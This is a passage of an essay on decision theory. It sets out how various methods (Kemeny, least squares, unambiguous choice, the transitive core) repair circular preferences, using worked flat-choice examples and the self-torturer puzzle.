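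Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose a related rule for observed choices, based on what they call the *swaps index*. Take any ranking. For each choice the person made, count the options on the menu that the ranking puts above the one she chose, and weight the count by how often that choice occurs:

$$\sum_{(A,a)} f(A,a)\cdot\bigl|\{x\in A : x \text{ ranks above } a\}\bigr|.$$

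Here *f*(*A*, *a*) is the share of all her choices in which she faced menu *A* and chose *a*. The rule picks the ranking with the lowest total.

Suppose Ruth chose five times between the river and courtyard flats, five times between the courtyard and station flats, and once between the station and river flats. The ranking river, courtyard, station then has a total of 1/11, and every other ranking has at least 5/11. The rule reverses her slight preference only because she rarely faced that choice. If a letting agent keeps asking her about the station and river flats, so that she makes that choice twenty times and each of the others once, the ranking that reverses her slight preference has a total of 20/22. The two rankings that reverse only one strong preference have totals of 1/22 each. Both keep her slight preference for the better kitchen, which is now the only preference the rule is certain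 to keep.

The index weights a choice by how many places it falls below the best available option, so choosing the worst of ten options counts nine times as heavily as choosing the second best. But it doesn't measure the gap between neighbouring places, which may be large or tiny.

Weighting by frequency makes more sense if the inconsistencies are mistakes. Suppose Ruth has a settled ranking and sometimes picks the wrong flat through inattention. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their rule recovers her ranking if every menu occurs in the data and, for each pair, she picks the better option more often than the worse one across the menus that contain both. Given enough data, a preference that she follows 55% of the time then survives as surely as one she follows 95% of the time. Many standard models of error meet this condition, including random utility models in which the errors for different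 options follow the same distribution. But if Ruth only chooses between two flats at a time and always follows her circular preferences, no ranking meets the condition.

### Sharing the change out

Jiang and colleagues themselves favour a method that uses the strengths. It gives each flat a score and makes the gaps between the scores as close as possible to Ruth's strengths. With scores *r*, *c* and *s* for the river, courtyard and station flats, it minimises

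$$(r-c-5)^2+(c-s-5)^2+(s-r-1)^2.$$

Going once round the circle has to bring the score back to where it started, so the three gaps must add up to 0. Ruth's strengths add up to 11, a total that Jiang and colleagues call the *curl*, borrowing a term from vector calculus. The method therefore has to take 11 out of her strengths altogether, and the sum of squares is smallest when it takes the same amount, 11/3, out of each:

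$$r-c=5-\tfrac{11}{3}=\tfrac43,\qquad c-s=5-\tfrac{11}{3}=\tfrac43,\qquad s-r=1-\tfrac{11}{3}=-\tfrac83.$$

The river flat scores 1.33, the courtyard flat 0 and the station flat −1.33. (The crude scoring that gave the flats 9, 0 and −9 at the start was the same method with strengths of 10, 10 and 1, and with every score multiplied by three.)

Both strong preferences have shrunk from 5 to 1.33, and the slight preference has become a preference of 2.67 the other way. The two flats that Ruth can hardly choose between are now the furthest apart. If both strong preferences had kept their full strength, the river flat would be 10 above the station flat. So least squares reverses her slight preference, but it also narrows that gap from 10 to 2.67 because she finds the two flats nearly equal.

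In a circle of three, a preference keeps its direction under this method only if it is stronger than the average of the other two. The weakest never is, and the middle one may not be. If Ruth preferred the courtyard flat to the station flat by only 2, the curl would be 8, each strength would fall by 2.67, and the courtyard flat would end up 0.67 below the station flat. The resulting ranking, river, station, courtyard, would reverse two of her preferences, whereas the amended version of Kemeny's rule would reverse only the weakest.

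Jiang and colleagues also consider adding up the sizes of the misses without squaring them, which makes the result less sensitive to extreme values. For Ruth, this method doesn't settle whether the slight preference survives, because the misses add up to 11 however one divides the 11 among her three preferences. One could take all 11 from the slight preference, or take 5.5 from each strong preference and nothing from the slight one. The second option puts the station flat half a point above the courtyard flat and the courtyard flat half a point above the river flat, which keeps her slight preference at its original strength but reverses both strong ones. It is one of the closest consistent versions of her preferences when the misses are simply added, but not when they are squared first.

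Least squares does at least provide a measure of how well its scores fit. The squares of Ruth's original strengths add up to 51, and the squares of the misses add up to about 40, so the scores account for only about a fifth of the original total. Jiang and colleagues regard large misses as a sign that no reasonable ranking exists. They add that cycles need not be errors and may be a real feature of a group's judgements, or of one person's if she uses several criteria.

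The warning would hardly change if Ruth's slight preference went the other way. If she preferred the river flat to the station flat by 1, her preferences would be transitive, but the curl would still be 9. The two steps of 5 imply a gap of 10 between these flats, and she feels a gap of about 1 either way. On this measure, most of the inconsistency therefore comes from the preference's small size rather than its direction.

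With a longer list of options, the method can also show where the inconsistency is. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, gourmets may have no consistent ranking of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or of caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet almost all of them may prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The large difference between the groups is then reliable even though the small differences within them are not.

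### Leaving pairs unranked

A rule need not rank every pair of options. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) sets out in full the rule that left Dennis's two coffees unranked. Under this rule, called *unambiguous choice*, *x* ranks above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. To apply it to Ruth, we need to know which flat she would choose if all three were available.

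The result depends on which flat she picks when all three are available. Suppose she picks the river flat. She then never chooses the courtyard flat when the river flat is available, so her preference for the river flat over the courtyard flat stands. She never chooses the station flat when the courtyard flat is available, so her preference for the courtyard flat over the station flat also stands. But she chooses the station flat over the river flat when only those two are available, and the river flat when all three are, so her preference between those two stays unresolved.

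| Ruth's pick from all three | Preferences that stand | Open pair |
|---|---|---|
| River | River over courtyard, courtyard over station | Station and river |
| Courtyard | Courtyard over station, station over river | River and courtyard |
| Station | Station over river, river over courtyard | Courtyard and station |

The rule always suspends the preference that counts against the flat Ruth picks. It does not depend on how strong her preferences are, but her choice probably does. In the river flat she would have a complaint of strength 1, and in either of the others a complaint of strength 5. If she wants to avoid the bigger complaint, she picks the river flat and the rule suspends her slight preference.

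If the data contained only her choices between pairs, and none from all three flats, the rule would reproduce the circle, so Bernheim and Rangel assume that the data cover every finite set of options. They prove that unambiguous choice never runs in a circle, although it need not be transitive. They also prove that it is the most informative relation that never ranks anything on a menu above an option the person was willing to choose from that menu.

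A stricter rule tests each preference against every other option. The *transitive core*, which Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, defines, ranks *x* at least as high as *y* if two conditions hold for every option *z*:

- if the person likes *z* at least as much as *x*, she also likes *z* at least as much as *y*
- if she likes *y* at least as much as *z*, she also likes *x* at least as much as *z*

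Ruth's preference for the river flat over the courtyard flat fails because she prefers the station flat to the river flat but not to the courtyard flat. Her preference for the courtyard flat over the station flat fails in the same way because of the river flat, and her slight preference for the station flat over the river flat fails because of the courtyard flat. The method therefore leaves all three pairs unranked, removing both strong preferences along with the slight one.

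| Rule | River and courtyard | Courtyard and station | Station and river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's own preferences | River by 5 | Courtyard by 5 | Station by 1 |
| Least change, counting strength | River | Courtyard | River |
| Least squares | River by 1.33 | Courtyard by 1.33 | River by 2.67 |
| Unambiguous choice, if she picks river from all three | River | Courtyard | Open |
| Transitive core | Open | Open | Open |

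The problem behind the empty last row affects any rule that uses only the directions of Ruth's preferences and treats all options alike, including Nishimura's. Those directions stay the same if the river flat is renamed "courtyard", the courtyard flat "station" and the station flat "river". Such a rule therefore cannot put river above courtyard without also putting courtyard above station and station above river, so a transitive result must leave all three flats unranked or tied. Kemeny's rule in its original form has the same symmetry and returns three rankings. Telling Ruth's small preference from her large ones requires more information than their directions, such as their strengths, their frequencies or her choice from all three flats.

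### The price of an open pair

Leaving a pair open does less damage to a slight preference than reversing it, but it gives less guidance, sometimes much less. The person described earlier always prefers the higher-numbered of two shapes, except that she prefers shape 0 to shape 101. Kemeny's rule reverses that one preference and keeps the rest. Nishimura works through a case of the same form, in which the transitive core keeps the order of everything between the two ends and leaves open every pair that includes either end. With 102 shapes, a single exception leaves 201 pairs open.

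Large differences often survive outside the circle. Suppose there is also a damp basement flat, which Ruth would take only if she had no alternative. Unambiguous choice and the transitive core both rank the other three flats above it. Someone acting for Ruth would not know which of the three to take, but would know to avoid the basement.

The transitive core can also recover preferences too slight for the person to notice. Suppose a man likes his lemonade sweet but cannot taste a difference of 1 gram of sugar or less. He has no preference between a glass with 10 grams and one with 10.4 grams. But he can tell that a glass with 11.2 grams is sweeter than the first, and cannot tell that it is sweeter than the second. The transitive core ranks the 10.4-gram glass above the 10-gram one because every other glass either supports that ranking or has no bearing on it. Nishimura proves that the method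 recovers the whole order in cases like this, provided that the options vary continuously and the best and worst are more than two thresholds apart. Ruth's case differs because the third flat contradicts each of her preferences.

Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, suggest describing a person by two relations instead of one. The first contains the comparisons she finds obvious, and it must be transitive but may have gaps. The second contains her choice from every pair, and it may contain cycles. Her choices must include the obvious comparisons and be transitive with respect to them. She chooses the courtyard flat over the station flat, so if the river flat were obviously better than the courtyard flat, she would have to choose the river flat over the station flat. She doesn't, and the same reasoning applies to her other two preferences among the flats, so none of the three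 can count as obvious, however strongly she feels. All three remain in the second relation, so this approach loses none of them.

Keeping all the conflicting preferences on record is of little use to someone who has to act. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but her answers conflict. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker propose correcting such answers by formula. They fit a psychological model to the answers, with one parameter for how heavily the patient weighs losses and others for how she distorts probabilities. They then replace those parameters with the values that expected utility theory requires, and use the result to choose the treatment. Leaving the treatments unranked may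 be more honest, but the doctor would still have to choose one on other grounds.

### When the slightest preference is the sound one

Dropping the weakest preference seems sensible for Ruth, because it gives her the least to object to. But the rule requires the strengths of her preferences to be measured on the same scale in every comparison, and the way someone asks a question can change those strengths a great deal. The experiments in which people revised their inconsistent choices do not show whether they dropped their weakest preference.

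Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students to value a coffee mug. They gave some students a mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back, and asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Students in both groups could leave with the same things, but the median value was $7.12 for those selling and $3.12 for those choosing. The usual explanation is that people give more weight to losing something than to gaining it.

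Suppose a researcher asks Hannah about a mug, a bowl and a jug. He gives her the mug, and she would want $3.50 to swap it for the bowl. On another day he gives her the bowl, and she would want $3.50 to swap it for the jug. When she holds neither the jug nor the mug, she values the jug $1 more than the mug. She has thought about this last comparison for years and always gives the same answer. Her preferences form a cycle with strengths of $3.50, $3.50 and $1. Dropping the smallest gives the ranking mug, bowl, jug, and so does least squares.

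Suppose that holding a thing adds $4 to its value for her, which is the difference between the two medians. Without that $4, she would prefer the bowl to the mug by 50 cents and the jug to the bowl by 50 cents. These add up to a preference of $1 for the jug over the mug, as she has always said. Her preferences were then consistent, with the jug first and the mug last, and both methods reversed their order.

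Keeping only the preferences that hold up however the researcher asks would be too strict to protect Hannah, since she would also refuse to swap the mug for the jug once she held the mug. Bernheim and Rangel would call ownership an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that can affect a choice but that a planner should ignore. If all her choices count, the rule leaves every pair unranked, because she keeps whatever she holds, but if only her choices with empty hands count, it ranks all three objects correctly. Someone therefore has to decide which choices count. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choice patterns alone cannot settle a similar dispute, about people who choose differently at different times.

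Infante and colleagues make the same point about the students. It seems irrational to value a mug twice as much because somebody has handed it over, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Hannah's case is easier because she is comparing two objects rather than an object and money. A fair comparison has her holding both or neither. She prefers the jug when she holds neither, and if holding adds the same $4 to each, she would also keep the jug if she held both and had to give one up. So there is a good reason, unrelated to strength, to trust her slight preference over the two stronger ones.

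### Whether there is a consistent person inside

We can correct for Hannah's attachment to whatever she holds because she has consistent preferences underneath it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this kind of correction *preference purification*. Economists who practise it treat inconsistent decisions as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues object that this pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the mistakes come from the shell, and the agent inside has consistent preferences that nobody explains.

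Infante and colleagues illustrate the objection with a cafeteria in which customers tend to take whatever food the staff display most prominently. They compare Joe, an ordinary customer, with SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the information ever published. They ask whether the position of the cream cake on the counter would still affect SuperReasoner's choice. There seems to be no reason why it wouldn't. If he likes cream cake about as much as fruit salad, no further fact or inference will settle which he should take, so something else has to, such as the cake's position. Correcting Joe's errors of reasoning would then reveal no hidden preference between the two. This is a particular problem for slight preferences, because the display is most likely to change a choice when the options are nearly equal.

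The objection does not apply to every choice. Infante and colleagues accept that a household has made a mistake if confusing tariffs lead it to buy the same electricity from a more expensive supplier. Everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, so there is a clear standard for calling this a mistake. They see no comparable standard for choosing between an apple and a Mars bar.

Nishimura relies more than the other economists discussed here on the assumption that a person has a complete and transitive "true" preference relation that her mistakes distort. Apesteguia and Ballester make a similar assumption when they prove that their rule recovers a true ranking, but one can also use the rule without it, to find the ranking that best fits a person's choices. Jiang and colleagues do not need the assumption, since they allow that a person's preferences may really be circular.

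Bernheim and Rangel can reply that they define welfare in terms of choice. They say a person's choices can guide someone acting for her simply because they are her choices, whatever goals may lie behind them. This avoids the inner agent as long as they count every choice. But they also allow removing choices she made when confused or manipulated, which Infante and colleagues say amounts to purifying the data. Without such removals, the rule often leaves too many pairs of options unranked to be useful.

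Hausman defends purification as a way of measuring welfare, but he denies that well-being consists in satisfying preferences, even purified ones. He regards preferences as evidence of well-being, because people usually choose with their own well-being in mind. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. On Hausman's view, overruling Ruth's slight preference harms her only if it makes her life go worse, and losing a slightly better kitchen may hardly do that.

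*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing *procedural* rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from *structural* rationality, which concerns how her attitudes fit together. If purified preferences were the output of flawless reasoning, someone would have to explain who does the reasoning. On a structural account, the preferences only have to fit together, so there is no need to assume an inner agent whose preferences are already consistent.

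This seems a good answer to the charge of bad psychology. But a piano tuner knows what each note should be, whereas structural rationality does not determine what each of Ruth's preferences should be. It rules out her circular preferences but permits all six rankings of the flats. So reversing her slight preference does not reveal what she really wanted, and whoever reverses it needs another reason, such as that she loses least that way. Ruth can accept that reason, or decide that the kitchen matters more to her than she had admitted. The unconscious patient can do neither, so her doctor has to choose how to repair her preferences as well as which treatment to give.

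## Many slight preferences against one large difference

Ruth's circle contains two strong preferences and a slight one, so if it is repaired by dropping the slight one, she gives up only a better kitchen. Other circles consist of many slight preferences and one very strong preference that closes the circle. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn 1990) gives the best-known example.

### A thousand steps at $10,000 each

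A man wears a device that sends an electric current into his skin. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1000, and he can't feel the difference between adjacent settings. At the start of each week he may try out various settings before the device returns to its previous one. He can then leave the dial alone or collect $10,000 for turning it up by 1. He can never turn it down. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) adds that he finds the highest setting intolerable during the first day's trials. At that setting he would pay any amount to be rid of the device.

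He prefers setting 1 with $10,000 to setting 0 with nothing, setting 2 with $20,000 to setting 1 with $10,000, and so on to the top. But he prefers setting 0 with nothing to setting 1000 with $10 million. ($10,000 is a lot of money to most people, but his preference for one more step is slight beside his wish not to spend his life in agony.)

Quinn thought that most of us are like this man. One more mouthful of cake gives pleasure and doesn't visibly change anyone's figure, but thousands of mouthfuls do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls cases like this "dynamic choice problems", in which each choice seems to suit a person's concerns but the series of choices serves her badly.

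### From mosquito bites to torture

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels use similar series of different kinds of unpleasant experience to argue that "better than" may not be transitive. Philosophers call such arguments *spectrum arguments*. Handfield's *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* gives a version with twelve states. It starts with a mosquito bite that lasts for many years, moves through a bee sting, a sprained ankle, a migraine, flu, food poisoning and mild torture, and ends with a month of excruciating torture. Each state is a little more unpleasant than the one before but much shorter. If each lasted half as long as the one before, the bite would last about 170 years. Each step seems an improvement, yet the mosquito bite is surely better than the excruciating torture.

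Yudkowsky spreads the harm across people instead. In his 2007 post "Torture vs. Dust Specks", he asks whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an enormous number of people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. His number is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below it. Many readers thought the torture was obviously worse.

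In a later post he connected the torture to the specks with a chain of comparisons. It is better for one person to be tortured for fifty years than for a googol people (1 followed by a hundred zeros) to each be tortured for one second less than fifty years. That is better than a googol times as many people suffering very slightly less. Enough of these steps lead down to the specks, so he concluded that the torture is the better choice.

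Starting from the mild end, all three arguments have the same premises:

1. Each state in the series is better than the one before it.
2. A finite number of these steps leads from the first state to the last.
3. The first state is much better than the last.
4. "Better than" is transitive.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 imply that the last state is better than the first, which contradicts premise 3.

Premise 2 is safe for a dial, but Handfield points out that for the spectrum it is a claim about what experiences are like, which evidence could refute. Jakob Hohwy suggested to him that the steps would be easier to judge if the experiences were more alike. But then it would be less obvious that a short, sharp pain at one end is worse than a long, mild one at the other.

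Premise 3 depends on the numbers. Temkin holds that a mosquito bite is better than two years of excruciating torture, however long the bite lasts. Handfield doubts that anyone can judge a bite that lasts for millions of years, so he uses a shorter one, which still produces the contradiction. His doubt applies even more to the dust specks, since nobody can picture a tower of seven trillion exponents. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's chain keeps every slight preference and gives up an intuition she already had reason to distrust. She may object that no single person suffers the total of all the specks, but then she has to say where in the chain the number of people stops mattering. The self-torturer doesn't have that reason to distrust his judgement about setting 1000, because he has felt it. If he accepts the chain, he ends up at that setting for life, with $10 million that he would gladly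 give back.

Handfield finds premise 1 the least plausible, because it requires every judgement in a long list to be right. If a person is 95% sure of each of eleven judgements, and her errors are independent, she should be 57% sure that all eleven are right. If she is 99.9% sure of each of a thousand, she should be 37% sure that they are all right. Her errors are probably not independent, since she makes every judgement for the same reason, that the difference is tiny. This makes it more likely that all the judgements are right, but also more likely that many are wrong together.

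### Differences too small to notice

The self-torturer might defend each step by saying that a difference in pain he can't feel counts for nothing. An example from Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) suggests what is wrong with this. In the version recounted in Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010), a man prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. He is given 401 cups that run from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the last, and he is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference means that two cups are equally good for him, the first is as good as the second, the second is as good as the third, and so on. The cup with one cube is then as good as the cup with five, which contradicts his preference. The contradiction comes from treating each small difference as zero,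 not from his preference for less sugar.

Luce therefore stops treating indifference as transitive, and his model gives the man a just noticeable difference, or threshold, between cups. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, for a finite set of options and a fixed threshold, someone's preferences fit such a model if and only if they meet three conditions:

- He prefers no option to itself.
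- If he prefers *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*, then he prefers *w* to *z* or *y* to *x*.
- If he prefers *w* to *x* and *x* to *y*, then for any *z* he prefers *w* to *z* or *z* to *y*.

Preferences that meet these conditions form a *semiorder*, and they cannot run in a circle. If someone prefers *w* to *x* and *x* to *z*, the second condition implies that he prefers *w* to *z* or *x* to itself, and the first condition rules out preferring *x* to itself. So a semiorder can describe the coffee drinker but not the self-torturer. The coffee drinker has no preference between neighbouring cups, whereas the self-torturer prefers the higher of two neighbouring settings because he gets $10,000 more and feels no different.

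Suppose each step adds 3 units of pain and brings money worth 1 unit, and he overlooks any difference in pain of 10 units or less. One step then seems to gain him 1 unit, and three steps seem to gain him 3, because he overlooks the 9 units of added pain. At four steps the added pain reaches 12 units and he notices it, so setting 4 seems 8 units worse than setting 0. His preferences already form a cycle, and every slight preference in it is a mistake, because each step actually leaves him 2 units worse off.

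Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* describes a similar response to the puzzle from Arntzenius and McCarthy's *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997). The self-torturer tries the settings in different orders and describes each one many times. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one 96% of the time. His descriptions differ greatly between the two ends of the dial, so they must change somewhere between neighbouring settings. If he cares about pain, he should treat that change as evidence that the higher setting hurts more, and eventually the money will stop being worth the pain.

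Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels now, in which case how he would describe the pain at other times is irrelevant. They also think the puzzle remains even if he can feel each step slightly, because taking $100,000 for a barely perceptible increase in pain seems as reasonable as refusing a life of agony for any amount of money. Arntzenius and McCarthy expect each further $100,000 to matter less to him as he gets richer, until even a slight increase in pain outweighs it. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that this may happen only after he has reached a setting at which he would return all the money to go back to 0.

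That can't happen if the values of the steps add up to the value of the whole. Then, if he would rather be at setting 0 with nothing than at setting 600 with all the money, at least one of the first 600 steps was a loss. The objection therefore works only if a series can be worse than the sum of its steps.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's smoking example is a better case. Suppose every cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent risk of causing cancer. Then no cigarette is the tipping point, because every choice is the same. On the standard theory, a smoker with stable preferences should smoke every cigarette or none. Yet someone who smokes a few and then stops for the sake of her health seems rational. Even if the pleasure is rarely constant in practice and the hundredth cigarette is mostly habit, it would be odd if stopping were rational only for that reason.

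### Twenty slight preferences against a strong one

An example with 21 states, numbered 0 to 20, shows how the repair methods handle such a circle. A woman prefers each state to the one before it by 1, but prefers state 0 to state 20 by 10. She trusts all 21 comparisons equally.

Adding up the steps puts state 20 above state 0 by 20. This keeps all twenty slight preferences and discards the large difference. The sum doesn't include the size of that difference, so the result would be the same if she preferred state 0 by 10,000.

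The least-change rule, which minimises the total strength of the preferences it reverses, keeps the large difference. Reversing that preference would cost 10, while reversing any single step costs only 1. But twenty rankings tie, and nothing in her preferences favours one of them. Suppose the rule reverses the step from state 7 to state 8. The ranking is then

$$7,\ 6,\ \ldots,\ 0,\ 20,\ 19,\ \ldots,\ 8.$$

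The best state is next to the worst. She had slightly preferred state 8 to state 7, but if her other preferences keep their strength, state 7 now beats state 8 by 7 + 10 + 12 = 29. The rule counts this as a change of 1 because it measures only the strength of the preference it reverses, not the size of the new gap.

Least squares shares out the change instead. Going once round the circle, her strengths add up to 30, so the method takes 30/21, or about 1.43, from each comparison:

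$$1-\tfrac{30}{21}\approx-0.43,\qquad 10-\tfrac{30}{21}\approx 8.57.$$

It reverses all twenty of her slight preferences and keeps most of the large difference. State 0 ranks highest, and each later state is slightly worse than the one before.

More steps would not help the slight preferences. With *n* steps of strength 1 and a large difference of strength *L*, each step ends up at

$$-\frac{L-1}{n+1},$$

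which is negative whenever the large difference is stronger than a single step. A thousand steps of strength 1 would all lose to one preference of strength 10, though each would end up only about 0.009 the other way. To keep her twenty steps, the woman would have to give each of them more than ten times as much weight as the comparison between the two ends. The self-torturer would, if anything, do the opposite, since he is surest about the ends of the dial.

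This result is easy to defend if a small oversight affects every step, as with the unnoticed pain, but it is harder to defend as advice, because a person who follows it never takes the first $10,000. However, the 21 comparisons contain almost no information about the middle of the series. If the woman also compares state 5 directly with state 0, and prefers state 5 by 5, the method keeps her preference for each of the first five steps, at about 0.70, and reverses her preference for each of the other fifteen, to about −0.78.

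| Method | Steps reversed | Best state | State 0 compared with state 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the steps | None | 20 | Worse by 20 |
| Least change | Any one | The last state before the reversed step | Better by 10 |
| Least squares | All twenty | 0 | Better by 8.57 |
| Least squares, with state 5 over state 0 | The last fifteen | 5 | Better by 8.22 |

One comparison over a moderate distance therefore lets us keep five slight preferences. It also suggests where to stop, which we could not learn from the twenty comparisons between neighbours.

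### Rejecting a step that nobody can point to

If at least one step fails, vagueness may explain why nobody can find it, as Christopher Knapp and Mozaffar Qizilbash argue. They hold that accepting slightly more intense pain for a much shorter time makes things better as long as both pains are awful or neither is. The trade can fail when it goes from a pain that isn't awful to one that is, but "awful" has no sharp boundary. Some pains in the middle of the series are neither definitely awful nor definitely not awful, and for those pains it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the next state is better. Every step therefore looks acceptable, although not every step is definitely an improvement.

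Handfield doubts this, because two pains could both be borderline cases of "awful" even if one is definitely worse than the other. He also points out that some philosophers think vagueness is a kind of ignorance: a sharp boundary exists, but nobody can know where it is. If they are right, one of the states may be best, and choosing among them is a gamble on which one. At least one of the person's slight preferences is then wrong, but the person can never find out which.

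Handfield's own proposal relies on incomparability. He imagines a man, S, who trades happily along most of the spectrum but hesitates between years of flu and years of migraine. S keeps whichever he has, even if the experimenters offer him a small bonus to switch, so he is not indifferent. The same happens at a second point on the spectrum. Handfield suggests that at both points neither state is better than the other and they are not equally good.

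As with Ruth's flats, a transitive ranking must drop at least two preferences in the circle to avoid reversing any. S therefore loses two slight preferences, leaving two gaps that split the circle into separate chains.

Two gaps also have a drawback, because they leave every state between them unranked against every state outside them, including the month of excruciating torture. Wherever the second gap is, S can no longer say either that torture is worse than the flu or that it is worse than the migraine. If he insists that all the milder states are better than torture, he needs further gaps near the torture end, or he has to reverse a step. Handfield allows for people who hesitate at many more points. In the extreme case, a person might rank only the mosquito bite against the torture, which keeps the large difference but none of the slight preferences.

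S's habit of keeping what he has is less arbitrary than it looks. The economist Michael Mandler has shown that, in a wide range of cases, people with gaps in their preferences avoid bad sequences of trades if they swap only for what they strictly prefer. Someone who swapped freely across those gaps could end up worse off, as the man with the Fabergé egg might.

This is harder to accept for the self-torturer. Hesitation seems natural in the spectrum, which trades intensity against time, but the self-torturer has to hesitate between two settings that feel the same when one of them pays $10,000 more. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, compares the puzzle with the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing them all does. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the self-torturer's problem is of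 this kind. Elson argues that their reasons don't apply to most vague projects and don't succeed even for the self-torturer. If he is right, the fact that each step seems fine is weak evidence that all of them are, because each removal of a grain also seems to leave a heap.

### Doing without transitivity

Temkin and Rachels would rather consider giving up transitivity, which would let a person keep all her slight preferences as well as the large difference. They respond to the money pump argument that a rational person would not keep acting on such preferences.

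Handfield replies with a case that involves no payments, in which the agent makes one final choice among all twelve states. Every state is worse than some other, so no state is best. If she concludes that all choices are equally good and picks at random, she may pick a month of excruciating torture. It is of little use for her to keep the judgement that torture is far worse than a mosquito bite if that judgement doesn't stop her from choosing torture.

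She could do better by considering how much worse each state is than the alternatives. Torture is far worse than the mosquito bite, whereas a middling state might be only a little worse than the next one in the series. Choosing the state with the smallest shortfall would keep her away from the torture without making her preferences transitive. But this method requires knowing how strong her preferences are, and it uses those strengths much as the repair methods do, so in practice large preferences again override slight ones.

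Duncan MacIntosh thinks a person with circular preferences can still choose rationally between any two options by taking the one she prefers, even if her choices leave her in a situation she would pay to get out of. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer also has a view of the series as a whole, and would never choose the last setting if he had to pick one from the entire dial.

### Keeping the preferences and stopping anyway

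Quinn argues that the self-torturer should decide on a reasonable stopping point and keep to it. This doesn't require him to change any of his preferences. If he stops at setting 25, he still prefers setting 26 but turns it down.

Michael Bratman tries to explain why it is rational for the man to stop at 25 as planned. If he abandons that plan, he has little reason to think he would keep to any later one, so he can expect to slide to 1000 and regret it. He won't regret stopping at 25. Tenenbaum and Raffman see no reason for such pessimism. A rational person knows that the last setting is unacceptable, so he could stop at 26. He would then have $10,000 more and feel no different, and it is hard to see what he would have done wrong. They make the same objection to MacIntosh's suggestion that he choose a stopping point at random from a roughly bounded safe region.

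Tenenbaum and Raffman do not rely on a planned stopping point. They compare the self-torturer to someone writing a book. Reading one more newspaper article never prevents her from finishing the book, but if she always reads one more, she will never finish. Someone buying milk on the way home who has passed six of the seven shops must stop at the last, but no particular hour is the writer's last chance to work on her book. Tenenbaum and Raffman call writing the book a *vague project* because no definite set of moments completes it.

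The self-torturer has two vague projects, living relatively free of pain and making a decent amount of money. On their view, to be rational he must succeed acceptably at both over the whole series, but at any particular step he may refuse the money without being required to. There is no best place to stop, and he has acted rationally if he stops somewhere acceptable.

This approach lets a slight preference decide a choice that will not recur. In one example, Barry has chronic back pain, and researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he may take the money, and probably must. They think the self-torturer may refuse an equally good offer because he faces a long series of them. They call these two judgements together Non-Segmentation, and say any solution should respect it or explain why it seems right.

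There is a simple argument against Tenenbaum and Raffman. Suppose a hundred identical injections would do Barry more harm than $10 million could make up for. Then the average injection does more harm than $100,000 can make up for. If all the injections are equally bad and each $100,000 is equally good, the same is true of every injection, so he should refuse even one at that price. To resist this, Tenenbaum and Raffman have to deny that the badness of the series is the sum of the badness of its parts. This is easy to accept for writing a book, since an hour's work may be worth nothing unless the writer finishes. It is harder to accept for pain, because the pain has to build up somehow if a thousand steps are to end in agony.

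White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both the planning answer and the vague-project answer incomplete. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, separates two claims that are easy to confuse in this puzzle. He grants that, each time, turning the dial may satisfy the man's preferences better than not turning it, but denies that the man therefore ought to turn it each time.

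Chrisoula Andreou's *Choosing Well* adds a second kind of judgement. People compare options with each other, but they also sort them into categories such as "poor" and "great". On her account, a person with circular preferences should not choose from a lower category when a higher one is available, and she may need a plan to avoid drifting into the lower one. The self-torturer can prefer each setting to the one before and still avoid every setting that he classes as terrible. Large differences then separate the categories, and slight preferences apply within them. *The Categorial and the Relational in Rational Choice* (Tenenbaum 2024) examines whether categories can guide the self-torturer in this way. An obvious difficulty is that "terrible" has no sharp boundary, so he may still prefer one more step when he is close to it.

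Under all of these answers, the man keeps his thousand slight preferences but doesn't act on some of them. That is a reasonable way to live with circular preferences, but it is less useful to someone who needs a consistent ranking of the settings, because none of the answers produces one. Even without a ranking, someone turning the dial on his behalf could stop at an acceptable setting.

### Seeing the whole series at once

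Full information may not remove the circle in the self-torturer's preferences, because he already has a great deal of information. He can try out the settings every week, and he knows exactly what he will earn and that the same offer will come again. His slight preference for the next setting doesn't rest on a false belief, unless he thinks that a difference he can't feel is no difference at all.

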